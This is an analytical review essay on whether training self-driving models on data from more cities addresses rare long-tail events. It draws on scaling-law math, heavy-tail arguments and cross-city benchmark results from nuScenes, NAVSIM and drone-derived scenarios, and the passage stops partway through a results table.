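# Does More Varied Driving Data Solve the Long Tail? Evidence from Moving Self-Driving Cars Between Cities

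## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Engineers once wrote much of that behaviour as explicit rules, but increasingly they record people driving and fit a machine-learning model to the recordings. Several companies now run such cars as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Many developers assume that recordings from enough different places will prepare a car for even rare situations.

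A self-driving car that drives well in Phoenix might be sent to a city where streets flood within minutes of a storm and the law differs on when traffic must stop for a school bus. The car may handle most of the driving there without trouble, but would data from Phoenix, or from twenty other cities, help it on a flooded street? This case is close to a real one. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened in San Antonio in late February 2026, and that April a flood swept away one of its empty cars, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The service has since recovered, and it opened to everyone in the city on October 14, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In November, Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that US regulators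 doubt whether a 2025 software recall stopped Waymo's cars from running those signs.

### New places and rare situations

The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the examples of a skid, a flooded intersection and an unexpected obstacle. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there were 10,000 such kinds of situation and each came up once every ten million miles on average, a car would run into one of them about every thousand miles.

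Data volume is the amount of driving in a dataset, measured in hours, miles or examples. Data diversity is how many different places, conditions and kinds of situation the dataset covers. A fleet that drives around one Phoenix suburb for a year adds a lot of volume but very little diversity. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It is usually the suspected cause when a model does well in laboratory tests but badly outside the laboratory.

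Driving in a new city is different from encountering a rare situation, though people probably confuse the two because both involve distribution shift. For a model trained only on data from Boston, an ordinary left turn in Singapore is new, because traffic there keeps to the left and the turn follows the near kerb instead of crossing oncoming traffic. But the turn isn't rare. Any car in Singapore makes several an hour, so a single day of recording there would supply many examples. A flooded road is rare in both cities, and a day of recording in either will most likely contain none.

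There is some overlap, since cities differ in their rare events as well as their common ones, and a company that adds a stormy city to its data will also collect a few more examples of floods. Still, a model could do very well on average in a new city and fail in every flood, because floods barely affect an average taken mostly over ordinary streets.

### How a driving model learns, and how researchers score it

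Most of the models discussed here learn by imitating human drivers. Each training example pairs a situation (camera images, the car's speed, the traffic around it) with what the human driver did next. For each situation, the model proposes an action or a path, a loss function measures how far the proposal is from the human's choice, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, write the quantity to minimise as E[ℓ(π(s), a)], where s is the situation, a is the human's action, π is the model and ℓ is the loss.

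Imitating human drivers is simple and efficient, and it has known weaknesses. Training treats each moment as independent of the one before, but a car that drifts half a metre from the path a human would have taken ends up in a situation that no human driver recorded. The model's own small errors therefore produce a distribution shift. A model can also learn the wrong cause. If drivers in the recordings usually keep braking once they have begun to slow down, it may learn "brake when already slowing" and never learn to brake for the pedestrian who made them slow down.

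The traditional score is displacement error, the distance in metres between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) averages this distance over a three-second planned path with a point every half second. The paper also reports a collision rate, the percentage of planned paths that would hit something.

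Displacement error is easy to compute but can be misleading. A driver joining a turning lane can merge now or five seconds from now, and both may be safe, but the measure penalises a model for choosing the one the recorded driver did not take. A model can also score well without using camera images. About 75% of the scenes in one popular dataset involve driving straight, so a "blind" model that receives only the car's own recent motion can match the best published displacement errors on it.

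An open-loop test compares a model's planned paths with a recorded drive, so the model's errors don't affect what it sees next. If the model steers slightly to the right, the next frame still comes from a car in the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the model's actions do change what it sees. After the same mistake, the next frame starts from slightly to the right, and the error can grow. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving, but they take far more computing time, and simulated streets and traffic are never quite like real ones.

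A benchmark that researchers from Tübingen, NVIDIA and elsewhere presented in *NAVSIM* (2024) sits in between. The model plans once, from real sensor data. A simple simulator then carries out that plan for four seconds while the other traffic moves exactly as it did in the recording, whatever the car does. The result is the PDM score, which runs from 0 to 1:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

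NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying in the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, TTC is keeping a safe time margin before any collision, and C is comfort. A plan that is perfect except that it makes only 80% of the progress it safely could scores about 0.92. If the same plan hits a cyclist, NC is 0 and so is the whole score. Naeinian and colleagues call NAVSIM a closed-loop test, while *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as open-loop. Open-loop fits the original design better, because the car never makes a new decision after an error.

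### The public datasets, city by city

Three public datasets recur in this research, and they draw on only four cities between them.

| Dataset | Cities | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, about 5.5 hours | Rain in 19.4% of labelled frames, night in 11.6% |
| nuPlan | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | 1,282 hours, with sensor data for 128 | No heavy rain, no night |
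| NAVSIM | The same four | About 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples | A filtered subset of nuPlan's driving |

nuPlan is about 230 times the size of nuScenes by volume and covers twice as many cities. But it has no night driving, because Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, left out conditions that would have degraded their automatic labelling. A dataset can therefore cover varied places but a narrow range of driving conditions. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, picked their scenes by hand, favouring construction sites, jaywalkers, ambulances and animals. Even so, their most common object class has about 10,000 labels for every label of the rarest, which they describe as a long-tail problem.

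NAVSIM's filter removes easy driving by dropping scenes in which holding speed and direction constant scores above 0.8. It also drops scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. This second rule was meant to remove faulty labels, but it could also remove very unusual scenes, such as one where the driver had to leave the marked roadway to get past an obstruction. A test set of 12,000 samples is also small for studying the tail. A situation that made up one in 100,000 such samples would most likely not appear in it.

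These datasets are good for isolating the effect of place. In zero-shot cross-city transfer, researchers train a model on one city and test it, without adapting it, in another city from which it had no training data. The cross-city gap is the difference between the model's scores in the two cities. For error measures, Naeinian and colleagues express this gap as the ratio of the error in the new city to the error in the training city, so 1 means no loss and 2 means that the error doubled.

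### Five premises

Developers seldom spell the assumption out in full. Put step by step, it comes to this:

1. Models fail in new cities because their training data lacked what those cities contain.
2. Training on more cities removes that loss, even in cities that contributed no data.
3. Error falls predictably as data grow.
4. It falls for rare situations as it does for common ones.
5. Lower measured error means fewer failures on the road.

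The premises can fail separately. Suppose that training on many cities removes the drop in performance in new ones but barely reduces errors in rare situations. A company could then expand to new cities easily, but its cars in every city would still make errors such as driving into floodwater.

A model may fail in a new city because its training data lacks examples of the driving found there, or because of the visual features it extracts from its images. Missing examples are the more obvious explanation, since cities differ in ways that matter to a driver. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, local customs in Pittsburgh about who goes first at a left turn, and crowded drop-off points at Las Vegas casinos. Data from Boston also contains no left-hand traffic, however much of it is collected. Differences between cameras are an unlikely explanation, at least in nuScenes,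 because Caesar and colleagues used the same model of car with identical sensors in both Boston and Singapore. Naeinian and colleagues test the role of visual features by keeping the planning part of the model fixed and changing the vision network and its pretraining. If that alone shrinks the performance gap between cities, missing driving examples cannot fully explain the gap.

Wayve, a British company that licenses self-driving software to carmakers, makes the most direct case for training on more cities. When it announced $1.5 billion in new capital, Wayve (2026) credited data from over 70 countries with letting its system generalise to new markets. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) argues that a model with varied enough training applies general concepts of driving to roads it has no record of, such as hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps. Similarly, someone who learned to drive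 in Boston can drive in Singapore after a short adjustment. The statistical argument is that training on many cities favours cues that are predictive in all of them, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, which predicts braking everywhere. The colour of the lane markings may help predict what drivers do in one city, but it predicts nothing across fifty cities, so training has no reason to rely on it.

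Wayve uses "zero-shot" more loosely than the definition above, to mean that it did no fine-tuning for a particular city. It had no earlier data from 219 of the more than 500 cities where it tested its system in 2025.

That error falls predictably with data is the premise with the best pedigree. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to data, model size or computing power, and it usually takes the form of a power law:

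error = E + A / D^α

Here D is the amount of data, A and α are fitted constants, and E is the error floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The exponent α determines how quickly error falls toward that floor as data grows. Ten times the data cuts the part of the error above the floor to about a third if α is 0.5, but only to about four fifths if α is 0.1. Researchers found such laws in language models, where they held over seven orders of magnitude, and then in several other kinds of data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) concluded in a Waymo report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, that they also hold for driving.

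Rare situations might follow the same curve for three reasons. More miles bring more examples of everything, including floods. Rare situations also share parts with common ones. A flooded road, for example, calls for slowing down and finding another route, as many ordinary situations do. And once a model handles the common cases, any further fall in its average error has to come from the uncommon ones. Elon Musk relied on something like this premise in January 2026, when he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026).

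This looks like the shakiest of the five. An average can hide large errors on rare scenes. If a model's error is ten times higher on one scene in a thousand, its average error is less than 1% above that of a model without this weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that learning slows sharply in the tail because random variation in how people handle common situations obscures the weak signal from rare ones. Both work for Mobileye, which sells a competing approach to self-driving, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument is mathematical and anyone can check it.

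Serious crashes are too infrequent to guide daily engineering, so developers want an error measure that can stand in for failures on the road. They have some grounds for trusting such a substitute. Baniodeh and colleagues report that closed-loop results improve as training loss falls. Wang and colleagues compared published scores for only eight models and found that displacement error had no significant relation to performance in a closed-loop simulator, while the PDM score ranked the models in nearly the same order as the simulator did.

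Results from a simulator may not hold on real streets, however, and a robotaxi's performance there depends on more than its model. The company also chooses the car's operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive without a human driver. A fleet that stays parked during storms will have fewer accidents in floods, even if its model has not improved.

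## How much rare experience more driving can buy

The fourth premise was that error falls for rare situations as it does for common ones. That depends partly on how quickly extra miles add situations the recordings lack, because a model trained on recordings has nothing to imitate in those situations.

### Counting what a dataset misses

Suppose that events of type i, such as a flooded underpass or a loose horse, turn up at random at a rate of p_i per mile. The chance that n miles of driving contain none of them is exp(−p_i·n). A car trained on those miles will go on meeting type i at rate p_i, so it meets events of types missing from its data at a total rate of about

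U(n) = Σ p_i · exp(−p_i · n)

where the sum runs over all types. How fast U falls as n grows depends on how the rates are spread.

The invented tail from before has 10,000 equally rare types of event. After ten million miles of data, 37% of the rare events a car meets are of unseen types, and after 100 million miles only about one in 22,000 is. If the real tail looked like this, driving more would solve the problem.

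But some rare events are far rarer than others. Rank the types from most to least common, and let their rates fall as a power of the rank, p_i = c·i^(−a), with a above 1 so that the total stays finite. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Types with rates well above 1/n have almost certainly appeared in the data, and types with rates well below 1/n almost certainly have not. The boundary between them lies near rank k = (c·n)^(1/a). Adding up the rates beyond k gives about c·k^(1−a)/(a−1), and substituting for k gives

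U(n) ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

Halving U therefore takes 2^(a/(a−1)) times as much data. In the table below, the total rate stays at one rare event per thousand miles, and only the spread of the individual rates changes.

| How the rates are spread | Share of rare events of unseen types after 10 million miles | After 1 billion miles | Extra data that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equally rare types | 37% | Practically none | 7 million more miles |
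| Power law, a = 2 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 4 times as much |
| Power law, a = 1.2 | 24% | 11% | 64 times as much |
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 48% | 32% | About 2,000 times as much |

At a = 1.1, about a third of the rare events a car meets are still new to it after a billion miles. Any real list of event types is finite, so the curve would eventually bend down towards the fast decline in the first row, but only once the dataset was large enough to contain the rarest types that matter.

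Biologists use the same sum when they ask how many species a sample has missed, and *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) collects the known results. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) applies it to machine learning, using a learner that only memorises its examples. The learner answers correctly when an input comes up again and fails on anything new. Its error still falls as a power law when the input frequencies follow one. So a smooth scaling curve is no evidence that a driving model has learned general concepts, since a lookup table could produce one too.

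We also can't infer the value of a from a measured scaling exponent for driving. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same power law in a general model of how people and machines gather experience, but shows that two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

### Surprises that never repeat

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, made a version of this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk to a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles. Its developer drives a billion test miles and fixes whatever goes wrong. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car meets each kind about ten times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring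 once per 100 billion miles, the car meets about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on how many kinds of surprise there are, and the two numbers the talk gives for that are invented.

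A company could, though, estimate the rate at which new types are still arriving by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once in its log by the miles driven. This Good–Turing estimate works because the expected number of one-off types in n miles is Σ p_i·n·exp(−p_i·n), which is n times U(n). In both of Koopman's cases, a billion miles yields about a thousand surprises. Hardly any of them would be one-offs if there were 100 kinds, but about 990 would be if there were 100,000. Engineers must decide when two surprises are of the same kind, however, and a company could make its estimate look better by grouping them broadly.

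### More miles or more cities

The calculation so far has not distinguished between cities. To separate the effects of data volume and data diversity, suppose that each city has 1,000 types of rare event and that a car there meets each type once per million miles on average. Of these types, 800 occur in every city and 200 occur only in that city.

After one million miles in city A, the data still lack about 37% of the common types. For a car trained on those miles, about 294 of the 800 common types in city B are new, as are all 200 local types, for a total of 494 out of 1,000. The other figures are calculated the same way.

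| Training data | Unseen share in A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles in A | 37% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 million miles in A | 14% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 million miles in A | Practically 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 million miles in A, 1 million in B | 18% | 18% | 31% |
| 10 million miles in A, 10 million in B | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 20% |

Two of these datasets each contain two million miles. Driving the second million in B instead of A cuts the unseen share in B from 31% to 18% and raises it slightly in A. For city C, which neither dataset covers, it makes no difference where the second million miles were driven, because C benefits from extra examples of the common types, and driving in A provides those as well as driving in B does. The unseen share in C cannot fall below 20%, however many other cities the company adds.

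The floor, which counts against the idea that data from enough cities prepares a car for the next one, comes partly from treating every local type as unique. Real cities share some types. Boston and Pittsburgh both get snow, and many cities flood. If each of C's 200 local types had a 10% chance of also existing in any other given city, thorough data from ten other cities would leave 35% of those types uncovered, and the floor would drop to about 7%. With twenty cities it would be about 2.4%. Under this assumption, more varied data does help in an unvisited city, because each new city may share some of its local types. A developer choosing where to drive next would do better with a place unlike the ones it already has data from than with a similar one.

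### If one rare event teaches another

All of these figures assume that a model learns nothing about one type of event from another, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out skill transfer and generalisation, which are a large part of machine learning.

A model may handle some events of unseen types correctly because of what it learned from other types. Let t be the share of such events it handles correctly. The rate of failures on unseen types is then (1 − t)·U(n). In city C, with fully local oddities, 20% of rare events are still new to the car, but the floor on failures falls to 10% if t is 0.5 and to 2% if t is 0.9. Raising t from 0 to 0.9 cuts failures on unseen types tenfold. With power-law rates, achieving the same cut through more driving would take 100 times the data at a = 2 and a million times at a = 1.2.

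However, a constant t lowers the whole curve without changing the exponent, so each further doubling of the data still brings the same small percentage improvement. For extra driving to bring faster improvement, t has to rise as the data grow. Wayve's claim that varied training teaches general concepts means, in these terms, that t rises with the number of cities. If t rose from 0.5 with one city to 0.9 with twenty, failures on C's local types would fall from 10% of rare events to 2%, even though none of those types had appeared in the data.

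The meaning of "type" is open to dispute. Here, two situations, such as a flood at night and a flood by day, are the same type if a model that has learned one can handle the other. A high t therefore means that there are fewer separate types than there appear to be.

Human drivers are the obvious reason to expect a high t. Most people learn to drive in under a hundred hours and then cope with situations their lessons didn't cover. But they also have many years of experience with water, animals and other people's intentions, which a model trained only on driving lacks.

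Some theory points the other way. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies deep networks on artificial data generated by a grammar, where a network can do better by learning the rules than by memorising examples. When some rules are much rarer than others, classification error still falls with the same exponent as for a network that only memorises, and the rare rules "cannot be deduced from more frequent rules". The result is less pessimistic for next-token prediction, the task used to train language models, where rare rules raise the error floor but don't change the exponent. It is unclear whether driving resembles these grammars, but a flooded road obeys the same physics as a puddle, so its rules are at least related to common ones.

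Familiar things can also combine into unfamiliar situations. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent dataset contains people, poles and stop signs. But 100 elements form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a dataset could include every element and still lack most combinations, which makes transfer more important but no more likely.

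What a model learns from common cases can also make it worse in rare ones. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had no rain and no construction zones. The essay suggests that such a system may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign. More data from common cases won't correct this error.

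Robotaxi companies already rely on people's ability to apply what they know to unfamiliar situations. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it can request help from a remote assistant, and Koopman doubts that robotaxis are viable for general use without such assistants. This works only if the software detects when it can't handle a situation, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly those situations.

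### When the examples are there but the model doesn't learn

The formula also assumes, optimistically, that a single example of a type is enough to learn it. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data include them.

At each training step, a program uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. Suppose that only safety-critical examples contain useful information, while ordinary ones push the parameters in directions that average out to zero. The ordinary examples still add noise to the estimate. If critical events make up a share ρ of the data, then under Liu and Feng's assumptions the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the calculation ignored ordinary examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance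 is at least a million times as large. The 2024 paper describes the variance as growing exponentially, but only because it measures rarity in powers of ten. Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gives the factor directly.

Existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios up to about a thousand to one, according to the 2024 paper, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Liu and Feng also say it is "not essential" whether the distribution has a long tail. Their argument and Koopman's probably concern different problems, so they needn't conflict. A single type of event that occurs once in ten million miles can get lost in the noise even if the distribution has no long tail, whereas Koopman's ceiling depends on there being a great many types, most of them absent from the data.

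The theorem's weak point is that two of its conditions suit different stages of training. It requires ordinary examples to contribute nothing on average, which suits a model that has already mastered ordinary driving. It also requires gradients to be about as large on ordinary examples as on critical ones, which Liu and Feng say is most plausible at the start of training. They add that neither condition has to hold exactly, but the ordinary gradients, and the noise they bring, would probably still shrink as the model improves.

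The noise might persist, though, if it comes from variation in human choices, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue, because each recorded choice still shifts a model that already has the probabilities exactly right. In their simplified network, a rare case with probability p contributes a signal of about p·T over T training steps, while the noise from common cases grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal stands out only once T reaches about 1/(d·p²), so a case ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many steps.

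For a power-law tail, this halves the exponent in the unseen-event formula. Halving the error therefore requires 16 times as much data at a = 2, about 4,000 times as much at a = 1.2 and about 4 million times as much at a = 1.1, which are the squares of the earlier figures. The construction also assumes no transfer, because it allows the right answers in rare cases to be arbitrary, so learning one rare case doesn't help with another. It shows how slow learning can get when t is zero, but it can't show that t is zero for driving.

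Two of Liu and Feng's remedies address these problems directly. One is to train on more rare-event data, including near misses, because a model also needs examples of avoided crashes. The other is to improve generalisation, perhaps by using models that have already learned from text and images far beyond driving, in the hope of raising t. Their third remedy is to make dangerous situations less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that detect what the car's own sensors miss.

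### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Miles are also used to measure how safe a car is once it has been built and trained. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take. The simplest case is when an event has not happened in n miles. By the "rule of three", we can then be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n per mile. This is because, at a true rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without the event is about exp(−p·n), which drops to 5% when p·n reaches 3.

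Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would raise the number of miles needed. The fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that its death rate was 20% below the human one, if it really was. The same comparison takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

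The estimates ran to centuries partly because of the size of the fleet they assumed. Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to figures cited by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers. At that rate, 275 million miles would take seven years, and Waymo has expanded since. Comparing injuries and crashes has become practical, but driving 11 billion miles would still take nearly 290 years at the 2024 rate.

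A good overall record would still show little about any one kind of rare event. If cars meet a flood once every ten million miles, they will meet about 27 in 275 million miles. Even if nobody died in any of them, the chance of a death per flood could still be around 10%, by the rule of three. The calculation also holds only for the mix of streets and weather in which the cars drove, so a clean record in dry cities is weak evidence about a wet one.

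Researchers have mostly turned to simulation in response. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) presents a simulator that can test a complete driving system and estimates accident rates by importance sampling. This method simulates dangerous behaviour more often than it really occurs, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. Liu and Feng object that such estimates can become very noisy in complex traffic, which has limited many of these tests to short scenes with few other road users. Koopman complained that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

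More recent work uses simulation for training as well. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) calls crashes "small data" and argues that reliable prediction has to draw on near misses or simulated events. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), motivated by Liu and Feng's problem, starts with a collision and works backwards to find how the vehicles could have got there. Driving agents trained on the resulting scenarios drove more safely in its tests. But a survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), warns that generated dangerous scenarios can be physically implausible or cover only a narrow set of cases, so a model may improve on synthetic events without becoming safer on real roads.

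## What happens when a driving model is tested in a city it has not seen

The first of the five premises was that models fail in new cities because their training data lacked what those cities contain. Naeinian and colleagues tested this premise in March 2026 on nuScenes and NAVSIM. The standard nuScenes test can't reveal this failure because its training and test data both include Boston and Singapore, so *CityGen* (2026) sets up its own Singapore-to-Boston test.

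### From Boston to Singapore and back

For nuScenes, Naeinian and colleagues used a planner called LAW. Its vision network, or backbone, turns camera images into numerical features, and a planning head turns those features into a three-second path. They kept the planning head fixed and swapped the backbone to see whether that alone would reduce the loss of performance in a new city. The standard backbone, a Swin Transformer, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with human labels. The alternatives were trained by self-supervision, which needs no labels. I-JEPA and MAE both hide part of an image, but I-JEPA trains the network to predict the features of the hidden part, while MAE trains it to predict the pixels. DINOv2 trains the network to produce similar features for different crops of the same image.

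Each planner was then trained on human driving from one city, either Boston (2.12 hours) or Singapore (1.68 hours). With the Swin backbone, the displacement errors and collision rates were as follows.

| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% |
| Trained in Singapore | 1.11 m, 0.62% | 0.87 m, 0.58% |

Moving a driving model from Boston to Singapore multiplied its displacement error by 9.77 and its collision rate by 19.34 (the abstract has 19.43, apparently a slip). Moving the other way multiplied them by only 1.28 and 1.07.

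Naeinian and colleagues link this asymmetry to the side of the road, suggesting that models used to right-hand traffic suffer more in Singapore than Singapore models do in right-hand traffic. But both moves switch sides, so the switch alone can't explain why error rises so much more in one direction. Part of the asymmetry also arises because each ratio divides by the error in a different home city. If we compare models within one test city instead, the Boston model makes 6.7 times the local model's error in Singapore, and the Singapore model makes 1.85 times the local model's error in Boston, which is a much smaller asymmetry. The pattern also doesn't hold for every backbone. With a large I-JEPA network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned during planner training, the ratios were 6.12 from Boston to Singapore and 7.67 in the other direction.

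The Boston model's path was already 3.55 m off after one second, which is about the width of a lane. A car can't normally move that far sideways in a second, so the planned speed was probably wrong, regardless of which side of the road the model had learned to drive on.

### Why a good ratio can mislead

The best self-supervised result came from an I-JEPA backbone pretrained on nuScenes driving images. After training in Boston, the planner had an error of 0.79 m there and 0.95 m in Singapore, a ratio of 1.20. Its collision rate fell from 0.65% in Boston to 0.49% in Singapore.

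In Singapore, this error is far below 5.86 m and close to the 0.87 m that the Swin planner achieved after training there. But the ratio makes the model look better than it is, because the model also drove worse at home than the Swin planner, with a larger error and twice the collision rate. Dividing the same Singapore error by Swin's home error of 0.60 m would give a ratio of 1.58. A more extreme example is a version of DINOv2 trained in Singapore, which had a nearly perfect ratio of 1.03 but drove badly in both cities, with errors of 3.69 m at home and 3.80 m in Boston.

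The I-JEPA result also depends on the image shape and the training city. Its backbone took wide images, and a version that took square ones erred by 4.05 m in Singapore. When the planners trained in Singapore instead, the order reversed, with the square version erring by 0.64 m in Boston and the wide one by 3.50 m. A large network with no pretraining erred by 0.68 m on that move, less than Swin's 1.11 m. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The paper also gives two figures for the best model's error in Boston, 0.79 m in one table and 1.38 m in an appendix. The appendix figure would make the ratio 0.69.

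Naeinian and colleagues pretrained the backbone on "nuScenes driving sequences" and don't mention leaving out Boston or Singapore. If they used both, the backbone had already seen Singapore's streets, though not what human drivers did on them, and the test wasn't strictly zero-shot. The result would still be informative, because it would mean that the Boston model mainly lacked familiarity with how Singapore looks, and that it could plan paths there without any examples of local driving.

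### Four cities in a simulator

On NAVSIM, Naeinian and colleagues used a planner called TransFuser, which combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The table shows TransFuser's PDM scores with a supervised backbone, multiplied by 100.

| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
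| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

The Las Vegas model loses almost half its score in Singapore, but this is weak evidence that unfamiliarity with the city is the cause. The model trained in Singapore scores only 41.0 there, slightly below the three models that had no left-hand traffic in their training data, and a model trained on all four cities reaches only 59.9. The test drives in Singapore may be hard, and 5.8 hours of local training data may be too little.

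The models were trained on very different amounts of data, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of place. The Las Vegas model beats the Pittsburgh model in Pittsburgh, so training on a lot of driving from elsewhere can work better than training on a little local driving. The benefit of more data is also limited, since the Las Vegas model was trained on six times as many hours as the Boston model but scores only 1.5 points higher in Pittsburgh and 3.8 points higher in Singapore.

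Self-supervised pretraining had mixed effects. In a camera-only version of TransFuser, an MAE backbone pretrained on nuScenes raised the average score in new cities by more than four points for planners trained in any of the three American cities. With lidar, the gains were modest and inconsistent. For lidar planners trained in Singapore, all twelve backbones pretrained on nuScenes did worse than the supervised one, averaging between 25.7 and 43.7 in the other cities, compared with 48.9 for the supervised one.

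### The same move with another planner

Performance dropped far less in a second test of the move from Boston to Singapore. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained the SparseDrive planner on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its displacement error was 0.61 m in Boston, and 1.32, 1.06 and 1.08 m in three districts of Singapore.

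The two papers appear to measure error the same way. Naeinian and colleagues average the errors over horizons of one, two and three seconds, and so do Fang and colleagues in most of their results. Fang and colleagues use a different convention for SparseDrive in one place, where its ordinary error is 1.13 m, and they don't say which convention their cross-city figures use. But 0.61 m fits the averaged convention and is about half the error under the other one.

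Both planners learned from essentially the same Boston recordings, which contained no left-hand traffic. Moving to Singapore multiplied one planner's error by almost ten and the other's by about two. Missing data can't explain that difference. It could explain why the second planner's error still doubled, though part of that increase may come from Singapore being harder to drive in, since even the Swin model trained in Singapore made a larger error there than the Boston-trained one made in Boston.

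SparseDrive may have an advantage because it receives the car's own motion as an input, according to *RoCA* (2025). A planner that must judge the car's speed from images could misjudge it on unfamiliar streets, which would fit the large error after one second in the Swin result. Nobody has tested this explanation.

SparseDrive's collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore, depending on the district. That is 10 to 51 times as high, but the ratios are again misleading, mostly because the planner had almost no collisions in Boston. Even in its worst district, its collision rate was far below the Swin planner's 6.19% in Singapore.

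Fang and colleagues also let SparseDrive adjust only 7,680 of its 86 million parameters during the test. The adjustments make its object detections more confident and bring its recent predictions closer to where the car actually went. This recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost displacement accuracy, with no training on Singapore beforehand. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses a reward function to adapt policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, with no recorded human driving from either city. The adapted policies did substantially better than the unadapted ones. A model that performs worse in a new city can therefore improve without demonstrations from local drivers.

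### Planners that receive no images

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners that receive a map and the positions of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians instead of images. The look of the streets and the quality of the cameras therefore cannot affect them. If unfamiliar-looking streets caused the whole problem, these planners should still drive well in a new city.

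The planners were developed on data from nuPlan's four cities. To test them elsewhere, Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from Berlin, Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and San Francisco into 1,182 simulated scenarios of 18 seconds each. In each scenario, the planner controls one of the recorded vehicles in closed loop, while the other traffic repeats its recorded movements. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, rule-following, progress and comfort.

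| Planner | How it works | nuPlan | All five new cities | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | Replay of the recording | 96.4 | 90.7 | 94.0 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
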